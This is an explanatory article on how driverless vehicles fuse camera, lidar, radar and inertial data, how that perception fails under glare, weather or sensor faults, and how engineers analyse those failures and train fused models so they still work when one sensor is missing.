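# Reliability of multimodal AI perception when sensors fail or computing power is limited

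## How a machine combines several sensors on a small computer

Robots, driverless vehicles and drones perceive their surroundings through several kinds of sensor at once. A learned model, usually running on a computer inside the machine, turns the readings into a list of nearby objects and free space. Engineers call each kind of sensor data a modality, and fusion means combining modalities into one estimate.

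Consider a small driverless shuttle that turns west late on a clear afternoon, with the sun just above the road. The image from its forward camera washes out to white, and a pedestrian on the crossing ahead vanishes in the glare. The lidar on the roof times the echoes of its own laser pulses, so it still returns the outline of the kerb, the road and the pedestrian. Whether the shuttle brakes depends on how its computer combines a useless image with a good laser scan over the next tenth of a second or two. (The shuttle is an invented example, and it supplies the worked numbers from here on. It drives at 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h, and carries six cameras, one lidar, several radars and an inertial sensor.)

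Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD ("Full Self-Driving") relies on cameras alone, so it has no laser scan to fall back on. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA has been investigating how it copes with glare and airborne material that obscures the view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before the crash. The agency has raised these as concerns but has not yet found a defect. It continued the investigation in July with *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

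### What each sensor measures, and what weakens it

A camera measures how much light reaches each pixel. The resulting colour, texture and fine detail make it the best sensor for telling a cyclist from a signpost. A single camera does not measure distance or speed, so a model has to infer both from cues such as apparent size. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026), this inference can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar light, with nothing in the output to reveal the error. Low sun, darkness, fog, condensation and raindrops all weaken the image. LED traffic lights also cause errors because they flicker, and a short exposure during the off phase shows the lamp as unlit.

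A lidar measures distance directly by timing the echo of a laser pulse. If the echo returns after a time τ, the range is R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object is 30 metres away. Darkness has little effect on lidar, but rain and fog weaken the echo. Its power falls in proportion to exp(−2ζR), where ζ expresses how strongly the air absorbs and scatters the light and the 2 accounts for the journey out and back. With ζ at 0.02 per metre, 30% of the power remains at 30 metres and only 9% at 60. *RESOLVE* (2026), a dataset from roadside sensors, includes rainy scenes in which even a high-resolution lidar missed targets at close range. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) explains that sunlight can also interfere, because sunlight reflected from the target adds to the echo and the receiver has to detect the pulse against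 a brighter background.

Radar sends radio waves, in cars mostly at 76 to 81 GHz, and measures both range and approach speed from the frequency of the echoes. It works in the dark and in most fog, but it measures direction poorly. Even a recent imaging radar resolves only about 1° horizontally, or 1.75 metres at a distance of 100 metres, so it can merge two pedestrians into one. Reflections from walls and metal surfaces also create ghost targets. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, report that contamination on the radar's cover weakens the signal.

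An inertial sensor records only the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation, 100 to 1,000 times a second. Software uses these readings to work out how far the vehicle moved between one camera frame and the next lidar scan. A constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.05 m/s², the position error is a quarter of a millimetre after a tenth of a second and 2.5 metres after ten seconds, so an inertial sensor needs regular correction from another source.

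The shuttle's camera in the opening scene suffers from sensor degradation, in which a working sensor delivers poor data because of conditions such as glare, fog, dust or dirt. In a sensor fault, the sensor or its data link stops working as designed, and the computer receives no data or data that is frozen, late or wrongly calibrated. Possenti and colleagues match these two problems to two road-vehicle standards. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall under ISO 26262, which defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail. Weather and glare fall under ISO 21448, which covers functions that prove insufficient even though nothing has broken. Possenti and colleagues still use the word "fault" for both, as does much of the research literature, so a paper on "sensor faults" may mostly cover degradation from conditions such as fog. The two problems need different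 remedies, since a second camera of the same type beside the first helps when a cable breaks but not when the sun causes glare.

### One frame, from capture to planner

nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, is the best-documented example of the processing chain. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded it with six cameras taking 12 images a second, a lidar spinning 20 times a second and five radars measuring 13 times a second. Because these rates differ, they triggered each camera when the lidar beam swept across the centre of that camera's view. Each image is stamped with its trigger time, and each lidar scan with the time its rotation finished. One rotation takes 50 milliseconds, during which the shuttle would move 25 centimetres, so software has to shift the lidar points to where they would have been at one common instant.

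The next step is calibration. To match a pixel to a laser point, the computer needs to know each sensor's internal geometry and its exact position and angle on the vehicle. *A Sensor-Centric Survey* reports that an error of 1° between camera and lidar displaces an object by 1.75 metres at a range of 100 metres, and a timing error of 10 milliseconds at 30 metres per second displaces it by 30 centimetres. For the shuttle, looking 20 metres ahead at 5 metres per second, the same errors come to 35 and 5 centimetres. A slow vehicle therefore tolerates timing errors better than angular errors, at least as far as its own motion is concerned. After the vehicle leaves the factory, temperature, vibration and repairs shift the angles and firmware updates alter the timing, so the guidance on sensor validation at roboticlab.eu (2025) recommends monitoring both as health signals.

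A separate neural network for each sensor, called an encoder, then converts the data into features, which are lists of numbers representing patterns such as edges, surfaces or the shape of a leg. The fusion step merges the features, and a detection step outputs a box for each detected object, with its class, position, size, heading, speed and confidence. Further software links the boxes from frame to frame and predicts where each object will go. The planner chooses a path and a speed using only these results. The survey describes how the 1° error could lead to a collision. The system matches a pedestrian in the image to the wrong laser points and reports the position with too much certainty, and the planner then accepts a gap that is too small.

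### Where the sensors meet

Designers can combine the sensors' data at different stages of processing. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed measurements, for instance by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching pixel. The model can then use every correlation between the sensors, but a small calibration error gives points the wrong colour. Attaching camera data to lidar points also discards most of the image, and *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) criticised existing methods for this. With the nuScenes hardware, a camera image has 1.44 million pixels, while one lidar rotation places at most about 14,000 points within that camera's horizontal view, or about one for every hundred pixels.

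Late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor and merges the finished lists of objects. It tolerates moderate misalignment, and if the camera's list is empty, the lidar's list remains. However, it loses weak evidence. Suppose each of the shuttle's detectors reports only objects above 50% confidence, and both detect a half-hidden child at 40%. The merging step receives nothing from either, although the two weak detections together might have justified braking.

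Feature fusion lies between these. Each sensor keeps its own encoder, and the model merges the features before detecting objects. This is now the dominant design in driving research. Most such models merge the features on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground around the vehicle divided into square cells that each hold a list of features. For the shuttle, a grid 100 metres on a side with half-metre cells has 40,000 cells and takes up about 20 megabytes at 256 two-byte numbers per cell.

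Lidar data fits such a grid naturally, since every point has a known position. A camera pixel gives only a direction, so the model estimates how probable each of a range of distances is for that pixel, spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities, and adds up the features that land in each cell. Liu and colleagues identified this conversion as a bottleneck and cut its delay more than fortyfold, which did much to make the approach practical. The usual way to merge the camera and lidar features, described in *SemanticBEVFusion* (2022), is simple. The model joins both sets of features for each cell into one list, then applies a convolution, an operation that combines every cell with its neighbours.

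When low sun washes out the camera image, the model still computes features from the pixels and spreads them over the grid. The merging step receives as many numbers as usual, but half of them are worthless, and nothing marks them as such unless training has prepared the model for such input.

### What the onboard computer limits

A vehicle usually has to run its models on one small computer, whereas a data centre can add hardware when a model is slow. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the resulting limits on memory, bandwidth, power and cooling. Memory has to hold the model, its intermediate results and the incoming sensor data. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 14 gigabytes, which is close to or more than the memory available on a Jetson Orin NX, a computer module for robots. Bandwidth, the rate at which data moves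 in and out of memory, is a separate limit. Six nuScenes-type cameras produce about 310 megabytes a second before compression, and on many of these computers the images share a channel with the model's parameters. Power comes from a battery, and heat has to escape from a small case that often has no fan. A chip slows itself down when it gets too hot, so a model that meets its deadline in a short test may miss it after an hour in hot weather.

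These limits all affect how long the computer takes to process each frame. *A Sensor-Centric Survey* gives 100 to 200 milliseconds as the usual time allowed between light entering the lens and a command reaching the brakes. The shuttle travels half a metre to a metre in that time. Fusion uses up part of it before any detection starts, because the computer has to wait for the sensor streams and align them. Lidar encoders are also poorly suited to chips designed for dense blocks of numbers, because they process scattered points. An overloaded computer can have the same effect as a sensor fault, because a camera frame that arrives too late is useless to the fusion step whether a cable or a busy processor delayed it.

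### Scores, and what an average hides

Most results on fusion models use two scores that Caesar and colleagues introduced with nuScenes, and papers such as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still report them. For both scores, a predicted box counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of a real object of the same class, measured along the ground. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages the result over ten object classes and four matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres).

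The nuScenes detection score (NDS) also asks how accurate the correct boxes are. It combines mAP with five average errors e₁ to e₅, for position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Two detectors from the original paper, long since overtaken, show the effect.

| | PointPillars (lidar only) | MonoDIS (camera only) |
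|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Position error (m) | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Size error | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Heading error (rad) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Velocity error (m/s) | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Attribute error | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| NDS | 0.453 | 0.384 |

The score is (1.525 + 3.00)/10 for PointPillars and (1.52 + 2.32)/10 for MonoDIS. MonoDIS, the camera model, detects objects about as well but estimates distance and speed less accurately. Its velocity error reaches the cap of 1, so velocity adds nothing to its score.

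Retained performance is a model's score with a failed sensor divided by its score with all sensors working. A model whose NDS falls from 0.70 to 0.56 retains 0.56/0.70 = 80%. This ratio can mislead without the raw scores, because a model that falls from 0.50 to 0.45 retains 90% but scores lower than the first model in both conditions.

All these figures are averages, and a system with a good average can still be unreliable. A reliable system still finds what it must find under stated conditions, including rare ones. The two detectors in the table have practically the same mAP, yet the lidar model's average precision for bicycles was 1.1%, against 24.5% for the camera model. Averages can also hide differences between conditions. In *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary cameras with short-wave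 infrared ones, which record light just beyond the visible range. Over all weather, the ordinary camera scored higher, with a best mAP of 0.437 against 0.365. When they searched some 100,000 image pairs for exceptions, they isolated 532 in which infrared was clearly better, and windscreen glare was one of the four recurring situations. Because they selected these cases deliberately, the count does not show how often such cases occur on the road.

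Suppose the shuttle detects 95% of pedestrians in ordinary frames and none in glare, and that glare affects one frame in a hundred. If pedestrians are spread evenly across the frames, its overall recall is 94.05%, less than a percentage point below the 95% it would reach without glare. The guidance at roboticlab.eu recommends figures tied to a condition, such as the range at which a system detects stopped vehicles with 90% recall on dry urban roads in daylight. For the shuttle, a useful figure would be the range at which it detects pedestrians with 90% recall when the sun is low and straight ahead.

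## Working out which sensor failures to plan for

Engineers planning for sensor failures start with the operational design domain, which is the range of places, speeds, weather and light the system is designed for. They list the ways each sensor can fail in those conditions, identify the harm each failure could cause, and rank the failures so that most effort goes to the worst.

Suppose the shuttle's domain is a fixed route through streets with a 30 km/h limit, by day and by night, in dry weather or moderate rain. Its top speed is 8 metres per second (29 km/h), so the plan has to use that figure instead of the 5 metres per second in the earlier examples. The route has no traffic lights, which removes a group of failures from the list, because only a camera can tell what colour a light is. Night driving adds others, because cameras perform worst in the dark. Dense fog is outside the domain,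 and the operator keeps the shuttle in its depot on foggy mornings. Fog still belongs on the list because it can form while the shuttle is out on its route.

### Seven ways for a sensor to fail

| Failure | What reaches the computer | Example on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | Nothing | The lidar's cable breaks |
| Frozen | The same data repeatedly, sometimes with fresh time stamps | A camera resends its last image for two seconds, while a pedestrian walks 3 metres |
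| Late | Correct data that is too old | An image arrives 0.3 seconds late, and the shuttle has moved 2.4 metres |
| Misaligned | Correct data in the wrong place | A knock turns the camera by 1°, which displaces a pedestrian 40 metres ahead by 70 centimetres |
| Partly blocked | Good data with a hole in it | A wet leaf covers a third of the lens |
| Noisy | Weak data, or data with random errors | Rain scatters the laser pulses |
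| Plausible but wrong | Clean, punctual data that leads to a false picture of the street | A shop window reflects a pedestrian, who appears to stand in the road |

Lost, frozen, late and misaligned data usually come from sensor faults, while blockage and noise usually come from degradation. Camera technology is now mature and total failure is rather rare, according to *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022). Lost data therefore should not be the main focus of planning, even though it is easy to imagine and easy to test by unplugging a sensor. Manufacturers have less control over intermittent failures and processing errors, and faults in a camera's analogue circuits are hard to identify in software while the vehicle is running.

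Plausible but wrong data is the hardest failure to notice because the sensor's own output contains no sign of trouble. By contrast, a lost sensor sends no packets, a frozen camera repeats random pixel noise that would change from frame to frame in a live one, and a leaf on the lens leaves a patch that stays still while the street moves past. Detecting a false but well-formed reading requires checking it against something outside the sensor, such as another sensor, a map or a physical law. The model's confidence does not help much, since learned models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in their training data.

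Perception can fail even when nothing has broken. Molloy and McDermid describe one Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light and another that mistook a cloud formation for a crossing truck. In Fierce Sensors' *Q&A*, Taylor Gage, an engineer at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, adds a pedestrian crossing painted to look like a row of concrete columns, which can fool a camera as well as a driver. He also describes a person on a skateboard, whose radar echo looks human but moves faster than a human can run, so the radar software may discard it as a false alarm.

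### Adapting failure analysis to learned perception

Safety engineers have long used two methods to find such problems on paper. In failure modes and effects analysis, they work out how each component can fail and what happens next. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, analysts follow the flow through each pipe and use a fixed list of guidewords, such as "no", "more", "less" and "late", to think of ways it could deviate from the design.

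Both methods work well for a lidar cable. A neural network is harder to analyze because it learns its function from examples, and no engineer has written down what it should do with each image. Its errors also depend on the scene. Molloy and McDermid therefore apply the guidewords to the information that perception passes to the planner. The planner has to treat this information as true because it has nothing to check it against. Molloy and McDermid use the term "hazardous internal system state" for cases where the information differs significantly from reality.

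They reinterpret most of the old guidewords. "No" now means that the system misses a relevant object, "as well as" that it reports an object that is not there, and "other than" that it assigns the wrong class. "Reverse" covers a change of sign, such as when an approaching pedestrian seems to be walking away. They drop "before" and "after", which concern the order of events, and add "intermittent" for an object that appears in some images but not others.

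The new word came from experience. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact, which is a "late" deviation. In the preceding seconds it had also changed its classification of her repeatedly, each time discarding the record of her movement. At one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes rather than across the road. A list of sensor faults would not have revealed either deviation, since neither requires a faulty sensor.

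To use the method, analysts first describe a scenario: the type of road, the weather limits, the vehicle's goal, the trigger, and what counts as success or failure. They then apply each guideword to each piece of information the planner needs. For a pedestrian ahead of the shuttle, part of the resulting table might look like this.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Hazard | Resulting requirement |
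|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Pedestrian missing from the object list | Lidar lost at night | Shuttle does not brake in time | Recognise lidar loss and respond before the next conflict |
| As well as | Pedestrian reported on an empty road | Reflection in a shop window | Sudden braking throws standing passengers | Compare with a second sensor |
| Late | Pedestrian first reported at 12 metres | Overloaded computer | Shuttle brakes too late | Limit the total delay |
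| Intermittent | Class changes from frame to frame | Sunlight flickering through trees | Predicted path keeps restarting | Keep the movement record when the class changes |
| Reverse | Negative distance | Software error | Planner acts on nonsense | Reject impossible values |

The last requirement is worth stating even if it seems obvious. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths, at least partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

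Many deviations are harmless. In one image from *The missing link* (2021), a detector misses several people at a crossing but finds the one most exposed to the traffic, so a vehicle that stops for her is arguably still safe. The paper calls the errors that lead to harm "hazardous misperception patterns" and builds its safety argument around them. For the shuttle, missing a pedestrian for half a second at 17 metres is a hazardous pattern, while missing one for a single frame at 35 metres is not.

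The British workplace-safety regulator HSE (2025) proposes "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" as further guidewords for AI, in slides that do not represent its official policy. The University of York cites an analysis that used a different method, STPA, which treats safety as a problem of control. That analysis produced over 1,000 causal factors for a single lane-centring system, so any thorough analysis needs a way to rank its results.

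Molloy and McDermid support their method with worked examples but did not test whether analysts who use it find more hazards than analysts who do not. The method examines one kind of sensor at a time, which is a sensible start because cameras and radars fail differently, but it does not address what happens when several sensors fail at once.

### Which single loss is dangerous

The shuttle's brakes slow it by 2.5 metres per second every second, which is gentle enough for standing passengers. They take hold 0.5 seconds after a pedestrian comes within detection range. This delay includes the processing time, a few frames to confirm the detection, and the brakes' response time.

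During the delay T the shuttle continues at speed v and covers vT. Braking at a rate a then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is

$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 8 \times 0.5 + \frac{8^2}{2 \times 2.5} = 4 + 12.8 = 16.8 \text{ metres}$$

Any combination of sensors that reliably detects pedestrians beyond 16.8 metres is good enough for this hazard. The ranges below exclude any contribution from the radars, which can merge two pedestrians into one.

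| Sensors working | Reliable detection range | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 40 m | 23.2 m |
| Lidar alone | 30 m | 13.2 m |
| Camera alone, at night | 10 m | −6.8 m |

Losing the cameras shortens the detection range by 10 metres but leaves a comfortable margin of 13.2 metres. At 8 metres per second, that is 1.65 seconds, or 33 rotations of a lidar that spins 20 times a second. Losing the lidar at night is dangerous. The shuttle detects the pedestrian at 10 metres, travels 4 metres before the brakes take hold, and has 6 metres left for braking. It hits the pedestrian at √(8² − 2 × 2.5 × 6) = 5.8 metres per second, or 21 km/h. By day the outcome depends on the light, and in the low sun of the opening scene the camera alone would be no better than at night.

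This gives the severity of each loss. Risk usually combines severity with likelihood, and the car industry also considers controllability, meaning whether someone can still prevent the accident. A driverless shuttle has nobody on board ready to brake, so controllability can't lower its risk rating. Severity also depends on what the system misses. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, propose a score that accounts for an object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and for the damage a collision could cause. Under such a score, missing a child 15 metres ahead should count far more than missing a parked van 60 metres ahead.

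A ranking of sensor failures can be wrong if it relies on existing safety ratings. ISO 26262 assigns the rating QM, for "quality management", to parts that need no special safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to argue that deficiencies in AI perception can arise even in QM-rated components and have critical safety effects. On the shuttle, the pump that washes the lidar's window might have this rating. If it runs dry on a muddy night, mud can block the lidar and leave the shuttle with only a camera that sees 10 metres.

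### When two sensors fail together

Suppose the camera and the lidar each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴ in any hour, or about once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from an event that disables both, which is known as a common-cause failure. With p for the failure probability and β for the shared fraction, the probability becomes

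$$P = \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2 = 5 \times 10^{-6} + 9 \times 10^{-9} \approx 5 \times 10^{-6}$$

This is 500 times higher. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each driving 4,000 hours a year, would average one double failure in 250 years under the first assumption and two a year under the second. The 5% is only an illustration, but β would have to fall to about 0.01% before shared failures became as rare as coincidental ones. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would widen the gap, because it would cut coincidental failures a hundredfold but shared failures only tenfold. Adding a third sensor would not help against an event that disables all three.

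Many things on the shuttle could cause such an event. If one power converter feeds both the camera and the lidar, a brief dip in voltage can restart them together. If one clock stamps all the data, a jump in that clock makes every time stamp wrong, but the two sensors still agree with each other. A low branch that bends a shared roof rack may turn both sensors by the same angle, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

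Weather is also a shared cause of failure, and it is not rare. If the shuttle meets rain heavier than it can handle in one operating hour out of 200, the probability is 5 × 10⁻³ per hour, a thousand times the figure just calculated. Changing the cables or brackets doesn't reduce this probability, so the operator has to manage the risk through the limits of the operational design domain.

The fusion network is the least visible shared cause of failure. An error in a software update can spoil its handling of both sensors, and so can the worthless features from a blinded camera. The 30 metres for "lidar alone" must therefore be measured on the fusion model itself, with the camera dead or blinded, because a separate lidar detector might reach 30 metres when the fused model, given a white image, does not. Molloy and McDermid expect perception systems to suffer many such shared failures because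 their parts are so interconnected, but they leave the analysis for further study. As a partial remedy, *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes running the integrity monitor and the fallback controller on a separate chip, so that they keep working if the main perception computer stalls.

The figure of 10⁻⁸ depends on two further assumptions. The first is that somebody notices the first failure within the hour. If a failed camera goes unnoticed through a ten-hour shift, the probability that both sensors fail during the shift is (10⁻³)² = 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is ten times higher. The second is that either sensor is sufficient on its own. The shuttle's camera is not sufficient at night, so the lidar has no usable backup then, and the probability of a dangerous loss in each hour of darkness is 10⁻⁴.

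### The dispute over adding sensors

Most developers of driverless cars combine several kinds of sensor. Tesla argues that this can make a car less safe, and it stopped fitting radar in 2021. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said its camera-based system had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise". Part of the problem, according to InsideEVs, was that the radar had poor vertical resolution and could give false signals from a manhole cover or an overpass. Elon Musk made the argument again in August 2025, blaming "sensor contention" and asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025). New India Abroad reports that in January 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said the cameras already capture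 enough information and the difficulty is extracting it.

Musk's question matters because a poor rule for settling disagreements can make two sensors worse than one. Suppose each sensor misses one pedestrian in 100 and reports a false obstacle once in 100 hours, independently of the other. If the shuttle brakes whenever either sensor reports something, it misses one pedestrian in 10,000 but brakes unnecessarily about twice in 100 hours. If it brakes only when both agree, unnecessary braking almost disappears, but it misses about two pedestrians in 100, twice as many as with one sensor.

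Gage recommends what he calls consensus-based decisions. If the camera detects columns on the road but the radar shows a clear path, the car should treat the camera as wrong. The same rule could be fatal in his skateboarder example, where the camera detects a person but the radar has discarded the echo. The right rule depends on which sensor is better at the task and how much harm each kind of error can do. A needless stop at 8 metres per second may throw a passenger off balance, while on a motorway it may cause a rear-end collision. False radar alarms were therefore a more serious problem for Tesla than they would be for the shuttle.

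Tesla's public evidence does not show that radar necessarily makes perception worse. Karpathy presented cases in which the new camera network did better than an older system that used radar, but the two systems were also different generations of software. A fair test would run the same network with and without radar. Tesla also continued to use radar data to check the labels on its training videos, where software had time to reconcile the sources. The radar data evidently still held useful information, and the hard part was using it in real time. Musk's claim that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways was wrong when he made it, as Futurism noted, because Waymo had been testing there with employees at the wheel since 2024. By February 2026, Waymo (2026) was reporting that its driverless service included a growing network of freeways.

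The main argument for using several kinds of sensor is that cameras sometimes see almost nothing. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports a talk in which Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, described a dust storm in Phoenix that blinded the camera while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. In another case, the wipers could not remove a tree branch caught on a car, so the car used its other sensors to return to the depot. Dolgov accepts that cameras are enough for driver assistance, or for roughly matching a human driver, but he says safety then stops improving before it is good enough for a car without a driver. In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, similarly says that camera-based rivals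 quickly reach 90% performance, but that this is not enough for driverless cars.

Companies that have already invested in lidar chose which of these examples to show. Electrek also cites Waymo's own figure of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles than human drivers would have had, and contrasts it with a poor record for Tesla's robotaxis. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the sensors, because the two companies also differ in software, operating areas and use of detailed maps.

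The common-cause calculation is a better test, and on it the multi-sensor side has the stronger argument. A spare camera helps when a cable breaks but not in glare or darkness, where β is close to 1. Better AI can extract more from a dim image, but it cannot recover a pedestrian from pixels that have saturated to white. Glare and airborne dust are among the conditions in the US investigation of Tesla's system.

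The calculation does not support every argument for adding sensors. Using different types of sensor lowers the share of failures due to light and weather, but does not prevent failures in the power supply, clock, mounting and fusion network they have in common. Dolgov says that Waymo's sensors are "not backups to each other", since their data merges into a single view. But Waymo said in its February announcement that lidar and radar provide the necessary redundancy when a camera's view is limited. Both statements can be true for different tasks. Lidar can replace a camera for finding a pedestrian but not for reading a traffic light, so an analyst has to check each task separately before multiplying probabilities.

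Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes another safeguard, a separate onboard layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo does not state whether this layer has its own perception. If it relies on the same list of objects, it will also miss any pedestrian who is not on that list.

The shuttle most needs a second sensor that can detect a pedestrian beyond 16.8 metres in the dark. A second lidar would reduce the probability of a dangerous loss at night from 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour if the two share 5% of their failures. That is a twentyfold improvement, compared with ten thousandfold if their failures were independent. Rain would still weaken both lidars. A radar that could pick out a single pedestrian at that distance would work in both darkness and rain, provided the fusion network can use it when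 the other sensors fail.

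## Building perception that still works when a sensor is missing

A surviving sensor helps the shuttle only if its fusion network can work from that sensor alone, and many networks cannot. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of BEVFusion, the bird's-eye-view model described earlier, on the nuScenes validation scenes. With cameras and lidar working, the model reached an mAP of 66.9 on the 0-to-100 scale that recent papers use. Without lidar, its mAP fell to 1.1, although the cameras still delivered good images. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) reports an mAP of 35.6 for BEVFusion run as a camera-only detector. The images therefore held enough information for about half the full score, but the fused model could use almost none of it.

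Losing the cameras did less damage than losing the lidar. The fused model scored 56.4 on lidar alone, against 64.7 for a lidar-only detector in the tests by Kumar and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two papers did not use identical models, but in both cases a simpler single-sensor detector beat the fused model running on that sensor alone.

### Why a fused model can do worse than a single sensor

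Training adjusts a model in whatever way most reduces its error on the training data. Only the lidar measures distance directly, so the model learns to take positions mainly from the lidar and to use the camera features for corrections.

As a much simplified example, suppose the shuttle estimates the distance to a pedestrian 20 metres ahead by adding a lidar estimate and a camera estimate, each multiplied by a fixed weight. If the lidar's typical error is 0.1 metres and the camera's is 1 metre, the best weights are proportional to 1/0.1² and 1/1², which gives 99% to the lidar and 1% to the camera. If the lidar fails and its estimate becomes zero, the combined estimate falls to 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 metres, even though the camera alone would still give about 20 metres. A fusion network is far more complicated, but its weights also stay fixed after training.

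To measure this imbalance, Kumar and colleagues blurred patches of the camera images, using the shapes of real lens dirt. The camera-only version of BEVFusion lost 41% of its mAP, falling from 35.6 to 20.9, while the fused version lost only 4%, falling from 68.5 to 65.7. When they instead removed lidar points at random, the fused version lost 27%, falling to 50.1. The small loss from dirty lenses is welcome, but it also indicates that the fused model relies little on its cameras.

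Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem because the layers after the merging step have only processed features from two working sensors and can misread anything else. In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested six fusion models with the lidar intact and the cameras impaired in various ways. In one test all six images were black, as if the cameras had failed, and in another they were very dark and noisy.

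| Model (mAP) | All working | Black images | Severe low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 69.2 | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| UniBEV | 65.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 62.0 | 55.4 |
| MoME | 72.1 | 63.8 | 44.6 |
| SparseFusion | 70.5 | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| DeepInteraction | 68.9 | 53.7 | 58.8 |

BEVFusion, UniBEV, CMT and MoME all did worse with dim images than with black ones, so switching the cameras off would have raised their scores. For the shuttle in low sun, a washed-out image may do more harm than a dead camera. Testing only with unplugged cameras would not reveal this.

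Some designs also need lidar to begin detecting objects. TransFusion, a widely used model from 2022, finds candidate objects in the lidar data and then refines them with image features, so without lidar it has no candidates to refine. *CrossRay3D* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that TransFusion fails for this reason, and that SparseFusion, which runs an extra detection step on each sensor, cannot function when either sensor is completely unavailable. Yet SparseFusion scored 55.4 in the table above, probably because Dong and colleagues fed it black images, whereas an absent input would leave one of its detection steps with nothing to process. Engineers therefore need to know what their software passes to the model when a cable breaks.

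### Removing sensors during training

The simplest remedy is modality dropout, in which the training software removes a modality at random so that the model learns to work without it. For a camera and a lidar, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f_\theta(m_C\,x_C,\;m_L\,x_L),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here x_C and x_L are the camera and lidar features for one scene, and y is the list of objects that human labellers marked in it. The masks m_C and m_L are each 1 when the training software keeps the corresponding sensor and 0 when it removes it. The model f has adjustable parameters θ, and ℓ measures how far its detections are from y. The two 𝔼 symbols are averages over the training scenes and over the random masks. Training adjusts θ to make the average ℓ as small as possible.

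If the software removes each sensor independently with probability p, the loss splits into four parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-p)^2\,\ell_{CL}+p(1-p)\,(\ell_C+\ell_L)+p^2\,\ell_{\varnothing}$$

The subscripts show which sensors remain. With p at 0.15, 72% of training examples include both sensors, 25.5% include only one, and about 2% include neither. Developers can exclude the last case, since the model can't learn from an empty input. A higher p means more training on one sensor and less on two, which can reduce clean accuracy. Dropout adds no parameters and no processing time once the model is in the vehicle.

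Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, used a dropout rate of 0.15. Their model scores 77.9 NDS and 74.9 mAP on the nuScenes validation set with everything working. With all cameras gone it retains 87.9% of its NDS and 85.2% of its mAP. With the lidar gone it retains 79.7% and 67.3%. In absolute terms the mAP falls to about 63.8 without cameras and 50.4 without lidar. (Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Height-Fidelity Dense Global Fusion for Multi-modal 3D Object Detection*, describe an unrelated model that is also called MambaFusion. These figures do not apply to it.)

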